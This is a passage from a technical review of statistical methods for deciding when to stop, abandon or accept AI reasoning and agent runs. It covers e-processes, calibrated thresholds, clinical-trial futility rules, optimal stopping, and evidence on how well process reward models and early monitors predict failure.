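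Fischer and Ramdas recover what is lost to overshoot. Suppose a run has evidence of 12.7. Another flag would raise it to 38, but 20 is enough to stop, so their method caps it at 20 and uses the surplus to raise the evidence after a clean step from 9.9 to 11.9. The average is still 12.7. The test never stops later than the original and has the same guarantee, but the tester has to know how the evidence behaves in good runs.

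Guarding against steps that will never happen causes the larger loss. If no run can last longer than 20 steps, the threshold in the flag example can fall from 20 to 10. The monitor then catches 70% of bad runs instead of 62% and stops 4.3% of good runs, still within the 5% limit, but the guarantee no longer covers runs longer than 20 steps. De la Peña and colleagues also show how to bound the false-stop rate for runs of any length using a calculation that ends at a fixed step. In the flag example with the threshold at 20, a 30-step calculation puts that rate between 2.6% and 3.7%, so even a monitor with no length limit could use a slightly lower threshold.

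In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate the lower threshold by simulation. They tested the method on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a developer adds to a model's text so that a detector can later recognise it. The null hypothesis is that the text has no watermark, and the detector updates an e-process after each token. They simulated 4,999 texts of 700 tokens under the null, recorded the highest value the e-process reached in each, and chose a threshold that 249 of them exceeded. Developers use the same ranking of maxima for verifier scores.

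For one detector, the threshold fell from 20 to 9.7. Its false alarm rate on human text and on unwatermarked text from a small language model rose from 1.0–3.2% to 3.0–6.0%, close to the intended 5%. When the watermark was weak, the detector's power rose from 93.8% to 95.0%, and it needed 55 tokens on average instead of 66. Another detector's power rose more, from 85.4% to 88.4%. When the watermark was strong, the detectors caught every text with either threshold, but needed about one token fewer with the lower one.

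Calibration can help much more when the original test is very conservative. In a simulation of 250 observations with a change halfway through, Ding and colleagues used an e-process that normally stays at 1 until there are strong signs of a change. Calibration lowered its threshold from 20 to 1.42 and raised its power from 51% to 78%.

A watermark detector is unusually easy to calibrate because its secret random numbers determine how the evidence behaves when there is no watermark. A computer can simulate thousands of unwatermarked texts without running a language model. To calibrate a monitor for agents, a developer has to run the agent and collect real successes, and repeat this if the maximum length increases.

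### Choosing between a schedule, a maximum and an e-process

A calibrated maximum is the sensible default for most monitors of reasoning or coding agents. It allows a check after every step, and its guarantee doesn't depend on a model of how the scores behave. It requires successful calibration runs (at least 59 for a 5% limit with 95% confidence) and a maximum length or other stopping point that is the same in calibration and in use.

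The developer still has to choose whether to take the maximum of the raw score or of an accumulated ratio. The raw score is a good choice if the verifier scores the whole prefix accurately, since that score already reflects the earlier evidence. An accumulated ratio is more useful if the verifier scores only the latest steps, because it lets several mild warnings add up. Learning the ratio uses up some of the calibration runs, so with only 100 runs the raw score is probably safer.

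A schedule is better when each check takes a lot of compute, as with a large prompted judge, or when finished runs show that failures become visible only at certain points. A schedule can also be combined with an e-process, because Ding and colleagues allow the threshold to follow any shape fixed in advance, and calibration then sets its height. They warn against making the shape very low at any one step, because ordinary good runs would exceed the threshold there, and the multiplier needed to prevent this would raise the thresholds at all the other steps.

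The plain e-process with a threshold of 1/α is the right choice when runs have no maximum length and the developer knows how the evidence behaves under the null hypothesis, as with watermarks. Developers may also turn to it when they have no calibration runs, or when the model changes too often to keep collecting them. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) stops mathematical reasoning this way, with the same settings for every model and dataset. Its null hypothesis is roughly that the monitored signal has no systematic upward or downward drift. The 1/α threshold limits how often such a signal triggers a stop by chance, but not how often the monitor stops a run that would have reached the right answer.

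## When should a run be abandoned as futile, and when accepted as finished?

A trial team that wants to give up early has to estimate how likely the trial is to succeed if it continues. The usual measure is *conditional power*, the probability that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumed treatment effect. Let Z be the test statistic at information fraction t, c the final threshold, and θ the value that Z would average at the end of the trial under the assumed effect. Then:

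> conditional power = Φ((Z√t + θ(1 − t) − c)/√(1 − t))

Z√t is the total so far, θ(1 − t) is what the remaining patients should add on average, and √(1 − t) is the standard deviation of what they add.

Conditional power can depend heavily on the effect assumed for the rest of the trial. In the earlier example of a trial with 90% power, θ is 3.24 and c is 1.96. Halfway through, Z would average 2.29 if the drug worked as planned, but in this trial it is only 0.5, so the running total is 0.35. If the drug does work as planned, the remaining patients should add 1.62. That would bring the total to 1.97, almost exactly the threshold, so the conditional power is 51%. If the trend so far continues instead, they should add only another 0.35, and the conditional power is 4%.

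*Predictive power* avoids choosing one effect by averaging the conditional power over all possible effects, weighted by how plausible each one is after the interim data. If the team had no prior opinion about the effect, the result is Φ((Z − c√t)/√(1 − t)), which is 11% here. This is higher than the 4% under the trend because the trend is only an estimate. A true effect larger than the trend would raise the chance of success a lot, while a smaller one could lower it by at most four percentage points.

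### Beta spending

A cut-off for conditional power doesn't directly tell a team how many useful drugs it will abandon. *Beta spending* starts from that number. The team chooses a function β(t) that rises from 0 to the permitted type II error, and sets a futility threshold at each look so that:

> P(no stop at looks 1 to k−1, and Z(k) at or below the futility threshold | the drug works as planned) = β(t_k) − β(t_{k−1})

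This is the alpha-spending equation applied to trials of useful drugs instead of useless ones. If the team accepts abandoning 10% of useful drugs in total, the O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows 2.0% by the halfway look, and the Pocock-type function allows 6.2%. In the example, the futility thresholds at that look are 0.24 and 0.75 respectively, so a trial with Z = 0.5 continues under the first function and stops under the second. The Pocock-type function also stops 77% of trials of useless drugs at that look, compared with 59% for the O'Brien–Fleming-type function.

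Abandoning useful treatments reduces power by less than the chance of abandoning them, since some of those trials would have failed anyway. Li, Herrmann and Rauch (2020), in *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs*, limit both quantities. In their example, a pancreatic surgery trial with one interim look halfway through, they allow at most a 5% chance of abandoning a useful treatment and a power loss of at most five percentage points. The resulting rule stops the trial if the one-sided p-value exceeds 0.22. Many teams use 0.5, which stops the trial only if the treatment looks worse than the control. That threshold ends half of all trials of useless treatments at the interim look, while the 0.22 threshold ends 78%.

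Li and colleagues warn that such limits hold only for the assumed effect. If the true effect is smaller but still worthwhile, the rule abandons useful treatments more often, so they recommend planning for the smallest effect that matters to patients.

### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility stop also prevents some false positives, because a useless drug with poor interim results can still appear to work by chance at the end. Suppose 10,000 trials test useless drugs, and a trial counts as a success if its Z ends above 1.96. Without a futility look, 250 succeed. About 28 of those had a Z below 0.75 halfway, so if the team always stops such trials, only 222 false positives remain. The team can then lower the final threshold to 1.90. Without the futility stop, 285 trials would end above that threshold, but 35 of them stop early, which brings the total back to 250.

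This is a *binding* rule, because the laxer threshold is justified only if the team stops when the futility look goes badly. If the team always continues instead, the 35 trials become false positives again and the false-positive rate is 2.85% instead of 2.5%. Under a *non-binding* rule, the team keeps the threshold at 1.96 and treats the futility boundary as advice. Ignoring the advice can't raise the rate above 2.5%, but the higher threshold slightly reduces power.

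The FDA's draft E20 guideline generally recommends non-binding futility rules, which leave a team free to continue, because the decision to give up usually depends on factors beyond the main outcome, such as safety data and other measures of benefit.

### A trial that could have stopped

The HOVON87 trial shows how much the choice of function can matter. It compared two drugs, lenalidomide and thalidomide, each added to standard chemotherapy for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The outcome was the time until the disease progressed or the patient died. The trial had no formal stopping rules. It ran to its end and found no significant difference, with a hazard ratio of 0.87 and a p-value of 0.12. (A hazard ratio below 1 means that patients on lenalidomide progressed or died at a lower rate.)

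Seefat, van der Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, went back to the data and added looks after a third and two thirds of the events. No design would have stopped at the first look. The second went as follows:

| Spending function | Events planned | Events at second look | Stop for futility if hazard ratio exceeds | Observed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
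| Pocock type | 503 | 335 | 0.85 | 0.88 | Stop |
| O'Brien–Fleming type | 393 | about 260 | 0.88 | 0.87 | Continue |
| Gamma family | 407 | 273 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Continue |

The gamma design would have continued even though its conditional power was only 14%. The three observed ratios are nearly equal, so the decisions differ almost entirely because of the boundaries.

Stopping after 335 events would have been correct, in that the trial never reached significance, but it would have saved only 42 of the 377 events the original trial needed. Recruitment was already complete, so stopping would have shortened the follow-up without sparing anyone the treatment. A trial designed with the Pocock-type function would also have planned for 838 patients instead of 668, and could have enrolled more people before it stopped.

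### Two exits for an AI run

A monitor can also have two boundaries, one for abandoning a run that looks hopeless and one for ending a run and accepting its current answer because further work seems unnecessary. Abandoning a run is a mistake if it would have succeeded, and accepting an answer is a mistake if it is incorrect and the model would have corrected it later.

Abandoning a run too soon and accepting a wrong answer too soon can both lose a run that would have succeeded, so a developer can set one limit for both mistakes combined. With 1,000 successful calibration runs and a 5% limit, the two mistakes together may lose 50 runs. The developer might allow 20 wrong abandonments and 30 wrong acceptances, and set the thresholds by counting first crossings as before. To tell which acceptances would have been wrong, the developer needs a record of each calibration run's answer at every look.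 Accepting a wrong answer on a run that would have failed anyway doesn't lower accuracy, but it still matters if users would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

Early acceptance and abandonment also interact, as efficacy and futility boundaries do in a trial. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 successful runs stop early with a correct answer, and the developer sets the abandonment threshold so that 50 of the other 600 cross it, a false-stop rate of 5%. If an operator later turns off early acceptance, the 400 runs continue and face later abandonment checks. If 20 of them cross the threshold, the false-stop rate rises to 7%. A binding rule is easier to justify here than in a trial because software can apply it every time, but any change to one stopping rule requires recalibrating the other.

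### A guarantee about the signal

Lee and colleagues' calibration-free method, introduced in the previous section, can abandon a mathematical reasoning run as futile or accept it as finished. After each block of reasoning, the model must give a provisional answer. The monitor counts how many times in a row that answer has stayed the same, up to eight, and smooths the count into a stability signal between 0 and 1.

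Two e-processes then follow the signal. The first tests the hypothesis that the signal doesn't systematically exceed its own slow-moving average, and the second tests the hypothesis that it doesn't systematically fall. The monitor accepts the current answer if the evidence against the first hypothesis reaches 1/α, and abandons the run if the evidence against the second does. Each new block multiplies the evidence in each process by 1 + λφ, where φ is the signal's latest movement and λ is a bet of at most one half, chosen from earlier movements. For the second process, φ is 1 after a fall and −1 after a rise. With α at 10%, seven falls in a row from the start are enough to abandon a run. The bet is zero on the first fall, and each of the next six multiplies the evidence by 1.5, which brings it to 11.4, above the threshold of 10.

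Lee and colleagues tested three models on four collections of mathematics problems, including AIME and MATH-500. They compared their method with Conformal Thinking, which sets its thresholds using 50 calibration runs. Full runs were correct 72.6% of the time. The table shows the best accuracy within each token limit, using the stability signal for the new method and the best of three signals for Conformal Thinking:

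| Tokens used, at most | Both exits: new method | Both exits: Conformal Thinking | Acceptance only: new method | Acceptance only: Conformal Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51.7% | 39.8% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| 60% | 61.6% | 44.5% | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| 80% | 67.7% | 56.2% | 69.0% | 68.3% |

The large advantage appears only when both methods may abandon runs. When they may only accept runs as finished, the two perform similarly, though the new method needs no calibration data. The provisional answers also take a lot of compute. In a separate calculation that includes this compute, the method reached 47.8% accuracy using half the compute of a full run when allowed to both accept and abandon runs, against 43.5% for cutting every run off at a fixed point.

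The guarantee covers only the signal, not the answer's correctness, and a model can settle firmly on a wrong answer. At α = 0.1, the monitor accepted a wrong answer early in 36% of the runs that would have ended with the right one. At α = 0.01, it did so in 19%. For the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, the rate at α = 0.1 was 61%.

The null hypothesis for acceptance describes real runs poorly, even as a statement about the signal. If it held, the average evidence at the end of a run would be at most 1, but Lee and colleagues measured averages between 158 and 1,118. This is probably because the stability count starts low and rises whenever an answer repeats, whether or not the answer is right. Lee and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that allows for drift, equal to α multiplied by this average. At α = 0.1 the bound is more than 15, which is no help in limiting a probability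 because a probability can't exceed 1.

Lowering α reduced wrong acceptances in every setting, so α can be used to adjust how cautious the test is. Anyone who needs a particular error rate still has to calibrate α on runs with known answers, as Lee and colleagues advise.

### Releasing an agent's output

When a wrong output is worse than none, the test for accepting a run should use a different null hypothesis. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) use the null hypothesis that the system can't solve the task, and release an output only after enough evidence against it. A type I error then means releasing an output for a task the system can't solve.

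The evidence comes from comparison with past failures. Before deployment, the developer collects wrong outputs that nevertheless received high verifier scores. Each new output gets a p-value based on how many of these *hard negatives* score at least as high:

> p = (1 + number of hard negatives with an equal or higher score)/(1 + number of hard negatives)

The method converts each p-value into a factor, which is large when p is small, and multiplies the factors to form an e-process. The system releases its current output when the e-process reaches 1/α, and abstains if that never happens.

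Cho and Sun tried this on MBPP+, a collection of short Python problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote ten successive programs for each problem. The monitor received the results of 30 tests, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. Of the 170 hard negatives in the pool, 24 had passed all 30 visible tests. Even a perfect score therefore gave a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146, so no single program could justify a release at α = 0.1. On one problem, the first program was wrong and the rest were right. Each perfect score multiplied the evidence by about 1.56, and the system released a correct program at the seventh step.

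The held-out problems included 148 that the model solved at least once in ten attempts and 30 that it never solved:

| Rule | Unsolved problems: released | Solved problems: released | Wrong among those releases | Average step of release on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, α = 0.1 | 0% | 77% | 0% | 6.3 |
| Single p-value, α = 0.2 | 7% | 99% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Stable, high test score | 23% | 93% | 3% | 2.5 |
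| Low entropy (a confident model) | 77% | 78% | 12% | 2.0 |

The e-process released 114 correct programs and no wrong ones, while the single p-value released 143 correct and 6 wrong. The e-process is better only if a wrong release does at least about five times as much harm as a correct one does good, and this ratio ignores the extra attempts. Zero errors in 30 problems is weak evidence of safety, since a true error rate of 9% would produce that result about one time in 17.

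The method's weak point is its assumption that, on an unsolvable task, the next score is no more likely to be high than a score drawn from the pool, whatever has happened so far. This can fail because a model that has written a plausible wrong program often writes it again. On one problem, all ten programs were wrong and each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, a score that only about a fifth of the pool reaches. The repeated score raised the evidence to 5.5, short of the threshold of 10, so the system correctly abstained. If the same score had kept repeating, however, the system would have released the wrong program at the fourteenth attempt. A wrong program that passed all the visible tests would need only six attempts. Repeating one mistake adds no real evidence, so a developer should at least detect duplicate programs before multiplying their factors.

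### When another step is worth its cost

Error control limits how often a stopping rule makes a particular mistake. *Optimal stopping* compares the value of stopping now with the *continuation value*, which is the expected quality of the final result if the model continues, minus a penalty for the extra computation.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, apply a simple version to agents that check and revise their own work. A repair fixes a wrong answer with probability f and damages a right one with probability d. If the present answer is right with probability b, one more repair changes the chance of a right answer by:

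> gain = (1 − b) × f − b × d

The agent keeps repairing while the gain is positive, that is, while b is below f/(f + d). If repairs fix 30% of wrong answers and damage 60% of right ones, the limit is one third. An agent with a 50% chance of being right should then leave its answer alone, because a repair would lower that chance to 35%. Wu and colleagues estimate b from eight yes-or-no votes by a verifier, after measuring how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers. The limit was 29% in one of their settings and 95% in another, so no fixed confidence threshold would suit both.

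In a stress test on GSM8K with a small Qwen model and mismatched prompts, five compulsory repairs cut accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%, while the stopping rule reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs. The rule beat compulsory repair by 61 percentage points, but it beat making no repairs by only 2.2 points, which could be chance. In a setting where repairs usually helped, five compulsory repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the stopping rule reached only 84.5%.

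The rule also needs a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones. A Llama model used as the verifier accepted right answers only three percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the estimates of its error rates were far off. The rule then kept trying to repair good answers, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. A cruder safeguard, which keeps the old answer unless the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes than the old one did, kept accuracy at 79.3%.

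#### Looking more than one step ahead

Wu and colleagues compare stopping now with making exactly one more repair. This comparison can end a run too early, because a step with no immediate benefit may show whether later steps are worthwhile. *Backward induction* accounts for this by solving the last decision first and working back to the present.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points for fixing a bug, and loses 1 point for writing a test that reproduces the bug and 3 for attempting the fix. In 30% of cases, the test shows that the fault is in code the agent understands, and the fix then works 90% of the time. In the other 70%, the fix works 10% of the time.

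1. After a good test result, attempting the fix is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, so the agent should continue.
2. After a bad result, it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2, so the agent should give up, which is worth 0.
3. Before the test, continuing is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0 − 1 = 0.8, so the agent should write the test.

A one-step rule would stop the run at the start, because running the test loses 1 and fixes nothing by itself. Attempting the fix whatever the test shows would lose 0.6 on average. The run is worth starting only because the agent can abandon it later.

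A real agent has too many possible prefixes for such a calculation, so a developer has to estimate the continuation value from finished runs. If that estimate is wrong, the method has no limit on how many good runs it abandons.

#### Where the two approaches disagree

A limit on false stops does not depend on how common failures are. As the previous section showed, when most runs succeed, a monitor with a fixed evidence threshold abandons runs that have a much higher chance of success than those it abandons when few succeed. It may therefore abandon runs worth finishing on easy tasks and continue hopeless ones on hard tasks. Optimal stopping instead adjusts to the success rate.

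It also adjusts to the remaining cost. If success is worth 10 units, a run with a 5% chance of success has an expected value of 0.5. It should continue if one step remains at a cost of 0.1, and stop if twenty remain at the same price. A flat threshold treats both runs alike. (The value of a fresh attempt changes this calculation for agents, as a later section explains.)

At some prices, the right decision is to abandon every run. If each run has a 30% chance of success, a success is worth 10 units and finishing costs 4, continuing loses 1 unit on average. The optimal rule therefore stops every run that would have succeeded, which is a false-stop rate of 100%. A developer who has promised users a 5% limit could not accept that, and a user whose task would have succeeded may not care that the average cost fell.

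Optimal stopping is the better guide when the developer pays for the compute, knows roughly what a success is worth, and has well-calibrated probabilities. A limit on errors is safer when someone else bears the consequences of a mistake or the probabilities may be unreliable. A developer can also combine the two by using estimated continuation values to choose the shape of a boundary, then setting its height on fresh calibration runs so that false stops stay within the limit.

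## How well does a score on an unfinished run predict how it ends?

A boundary based on continuation values needs a verifier that can estimate them, but many verifiers measure something else. A score on an unfinished run may reflect whether the steps so far are correct, how good the text looks, or how likely the run is to end well. These usually agree, but a monitor makes mistakes on runs where they differ.

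### What a prefix score measures

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a prefix as wrong once it contains a logical error, whatever the model does afterwards. A PRM trained on these labels learns to detect first errors. Because reasoning models often correct themselves, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a later step as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach, and as wrong if it builds on the mistake.

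The simplest measure of how good a text looks is its likelihood, the probability that the generating model assigned to it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that likelihood does not directly measure how useful the final result will be. A judge that rates the quality of the work so far has the same limitation.

Other verifiers estimate the continuation value, here without the penalty for extra computation. When a result is either right or wrong, this value is the probability of success, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines its process reward this way. The value depends on which model continues the run and how many steps it has left.

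Suppose a model has 20 steps to work out how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. In run A, it finds 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, and adds them to get 533, which counts the multiples of 15 twice. At the fourth step it notices the error, subtracts 66 and gets the right answer, 467. In run B, it lists the qualifying numbers in order, ten per step. Every line is correct, but the full list would take 47 steps.

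After step 3, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented, and higher is better):

| Score | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the steps so far | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Appearance of the work so far | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Continuation value | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A monitor that stops runs scoring below 0.5 would stop run A and let run B continue if it used correctness or appearance as the score. If it used the continuation value, it would stop B instead. Correctness and appearance are *myopic* scores because they don't account for what the model may still do.

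Developers can estimate a continuation value by completing the same prefix many times and counting the successes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats such counts as flawed labels, because the wrong third step in run A would get a high score. It uses a language model to find the continuations that succeeded only by revising the step, and counts them as failures. This makes sense for training a PRM to find errors. For a stopping monitor, it would make an accurate label misleading, since run A's value would fall from 0.70 to nearly zero. Anyone who downloads a PRM to use as a monitor should therefore check which kind of label it was trained on.

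Completing prefixes takes too much compute to be practical during a live run. Ten continuations of a half-finished run use about ten times the compute that stopping it could save, and the resulting estimate still has a standard error of 16 percentage points if the true value is 50%.

### Checks that never reject a good run

Some checks can stop a run early without predicting how it will end. Hariri and colleagues call a check *sound for rejection* if no run can succeed once its prefix fails the check. For example, a poem limited to 14 lines has failed once the model sends a 15th, and an agent that was supposed to keep a file has failed once it permanently deletes the only copy. A monitor can run such a check after every token without using any of its permitted false-stop rate, because the check never stops a run that would have succeeded.

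Most warning signs are not sound in this sense. An agent can fix the code after a failed test, and a model can withdraw a false claim in a proof. Even run B might succeed if the model gave up on the list and switched to a formula. Hariri and colleagues note that learned reward and value models generally can't make rejection safe, and that once a search has discarded every prefix of a correct answer, no further computation can recover it.

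Harmful text is a partial exception. A user can't unread a dangerous passage, so the run has failed as soon as one appears. This may be one reason some safety monitors catch nearly all harmful answers while monitors of reasoning miss many wrong answers. The classifier can still misjudge whether a passage is harmful, so its threshold needs calibration too.

Sound checks, which stop a run only when it can no longer succeed, are worth running first, but they catch few failures. An agent that has spent ten steps in the wrong file, for example, could still in principle open the right one. To catch the other failures, the monitor needs evidence that failure is likely, which may take a long time to appear.

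### When the evidence appears

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 complete failed runs from each of five benchmarks to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure, and a turn counted as highly relevant if its average rating was at least 4.

| Benchmark | Highly relevant turns | Average position of the first one |
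|---|---|---|
| Customer support chats | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| BETOLD (booking appointments) | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuasion for Good (asking for donations) | 9.0% | 59% |
| AppWorld (agents operating everyday apps) | 11.3% | 63% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) | 9.5% | 69% |

A human annotator rated 50 of the runs without seeing the models' ratings and found a similar pattern. The correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, depending on the benchmark.

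A monitor that had to wait for the first highly relevant turn would save between 16% and 41% of the turns in a failed run on average. Using up permitted false stops before then could also reduce its power, as in the earlier two-look calculation. Useful evidence could come even later than that turn, because the judges knew how each run ended, and a turn that looks damning in hindsight may look harmless during the run. It could also come earlier if several mildly worrying turns add up to a good prediction before any turn is rated 4. Baidya and colleagues say that the ratings don't measure how well a prefix predicts the outcome.

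They also built a predictor for runs where only a few turns carry evidence about the outcome. It adds a model that learns which turns mattered to the usual training on final outcomes, a technique called *multiple instance learning*. The model gives each turn a risk score and a weight, and training adjusts both until the weighted average of the risks predicts the outcome. These weights depend on the whole run, so another small network learns to estimate them from the prefix. The final failure probability combines the ordinary prefix score with the ten largest contributions from turns so far.

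With a simple threshold, this raised the best accuracy from 70% to 81% on customer support and from 69% to 80% on BETOLD. Always predicting success would be right for about 67% of BETOLD dialogues. The gain was only about two percentage points on each of the two agent benchmarks. On customer support, the evidence from individual turns reached 89% accuracy without the ordinary prefix score, but it came so late that the overall trade-off between accuracy and speed was worse.

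A separate component, α-STOP, determines when to raise the alarm. It improved a combined measure of accuracy and earliness by 3% to 42% over earlier trigger methods. Its α sets the weight given to accuracy over speed, so a higher α makes the monitor wait longer. Because α is not an error rate, setting it to 0.05 would produce hasty alarms rather than limit false stops to 5%. The training objective also gives false alarms and missed failures equal weight.

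### Early steps and what can follow them

PRMs have a related weakness. In *ReARTeR*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that answers complicated questions by searching Wikipedia in up to five steps. Their PRM predicted outcomes less accurately at the first three steps than at the later ones. They call this *early-step bias* and attribute it to greater randomness and uncertainty early on. The outcome may still be undecided after step 1, so some of the inaccuracy isn't a flaw in the PRM.

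One remedy is *lookahead*, in which the system generates a few more steps and uses the PRM's score at the end of them. The result depends heavily on which continuation the model happens to generate. Sun and colleagues reduce this variation by moving the current score only part of the way towards the next one. If the scores at steps 1 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.7, moving halfway gives 0.55. The lookahead ends after three extra steps, or earlier if the score changes by less than 0.05.

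Removing the lookahead lowered the share of responses that contained the correct answer by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points across two models and four sets of questions. Each set had at most 500 questions, so most of these differences could individually be due to chance, although all eight were in the same direction.

Lookahead can help a system choose between several next steps. It helps much less when monitoring a single run, because generating three more steps and scoring the result takes the same compute as letting the run continue for three steps and scoring it then. The main exception is when an agent's next actions might do damage and their effects can be simulated safely.

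Early prefixes are also hard to judge because a failed run may have started well. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions that a small Qwen model produced during training on mathematics problems, using a PRM to locate the first error in each. In 88% of the solutions, at least one correct step came before the error, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the steps. On about 300 solutions, the PRM and OpenAI's o1 agreed on the first error 60% of the time. The PRM placed it too early more often than too late, so the average correct part is probably somewhat longer than 34%.

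Liu and colleagues then tried to rescue failed solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem, cut the wrong ones just before their first error, and generated 32 new continuations from each cut. The continuations included at least one correct solution to eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 original attempts. They included none for one problem that it had originally solved at least once.

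The experiment confirms that some failed runs could still have succeeded after their early steps, so a monitor that learns to recognise those steps will sometimes learn to recognise good work. It doesn't show that continuing from a good prefix works better than starting over, because if all 32 attempts at a problem failed, the rescue could involve up to 1,024 continuations. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would fail all 32 attempts in 72% of cases, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 fresh attempts. When a verifier can locate the first error, going back to the step before it may be better than abandoning the run.

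### Hard tasks and failing runs

As Srinivasan and colleagues warned, a monitor can rank runs well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much this matters.

For example, an agent tried to fix two bugs from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs themselves and gives every attempt at the first bug a 0.1 risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 0.9 risk. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, but among attempts at the same bug it is 0.50, because they all have the same score.

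The AUROC compares pairs of one failed and one successful run, so it splits into two parts:

> pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC over all other pairs

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model on the same task. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, w is tiny. For one model with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, it was 0.07%. If a monitor went from guessing to ranking every same-task pair correctly and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003, too little to notice for a researcher who reports only the pooled figure.

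The study used four collections of repeated attempts:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B |

Only combinations of model and task with at least one success and one failure can contribute to the within-task figure. These made up between 22% and 41% of the combinations.

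On the SWE-agent runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared predictors that read the first few turns with one that knew only how often the same model had failed in its other attempts at the task:

| Information available | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
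| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 all the way to turn 20, while the pooled figure was about 0.66.

Monitors from other research groups did no better early on. The researchers rebuilt Automata and reproduced its published pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete SWE-agent runs, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. Another monitor, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps.

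They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the kind of signal that Ruan and colleagues use in their gates. The average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models. This makes it unclear how much of the token savings that Ruan and colleagues found came from recognising hard tasks. It doesn't refute those savings, which came from different tasks (crafting and shopping). Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a similar result for mathematical reasoning. Prediction from internal activations looked strong across problems but fell almost to chance within a problem.

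Scoring runs at checkpoints such as "25% of the way through" also inflates some published results. A live monitor couldn't use these checkpoints, because they depend on the run's final length. Automata had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% checkpoint, but only 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had about the same amount of text to read. The run's final length alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.61.

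#### How good a monitor would have to be

To test whether stopping runs early helps, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks the agent solved. They compared early stopping with *allocation*, which uses the budget first on tasks that look easy and likely to need few tokens. For allocation, they estimated difficulty from another model's results on the same tasks.

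With a budget of 2 million tokens, allocation solved 162 of 500 tasks with the Qwen model, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. On 250 held-out tasks with Laguna, stopping runs at turn 5 with the Automata monitor solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation, and was no better than taking the tasks in turn without a monitor. Adding the monitor to allocation lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which could be chance.

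In simulations with monitors of different quality, stopping at turn 5 improved on allocation only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors that had been tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a monitor that perfectly separated successes from failures within each task didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because an agent with a small budget attempts mostly easy tasks, so there are few failing runs to stop.

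These break-even figures apply only to the goal of solving as many different tasks as possible with a fixed number of tokens. They also come from a comparison with an allocation rule that used unusually good information: each task's average token use and the other model's success rates, which had a correlation of 0.86 with Laguna's. A developer whose agent faces new tasks wouldn't have this information, so a weaker monitor might be worthwhile. The finding that early monitors barely rank attempts at the same task doesn't depend on the budget or the allocation rule.

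### Later signals and hard tasks as a reason to stop

Defenders of early stopping can fairly point out that signals become more predictive during a run, at least for some models. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 at the first turn to 0.598 at the tenth. The study's results for turn 5 are also weak evidence about monitors like Wang and colleagues', which learned partly from matched successes and failures on the same task and raises no alarms in its first 20 steps.

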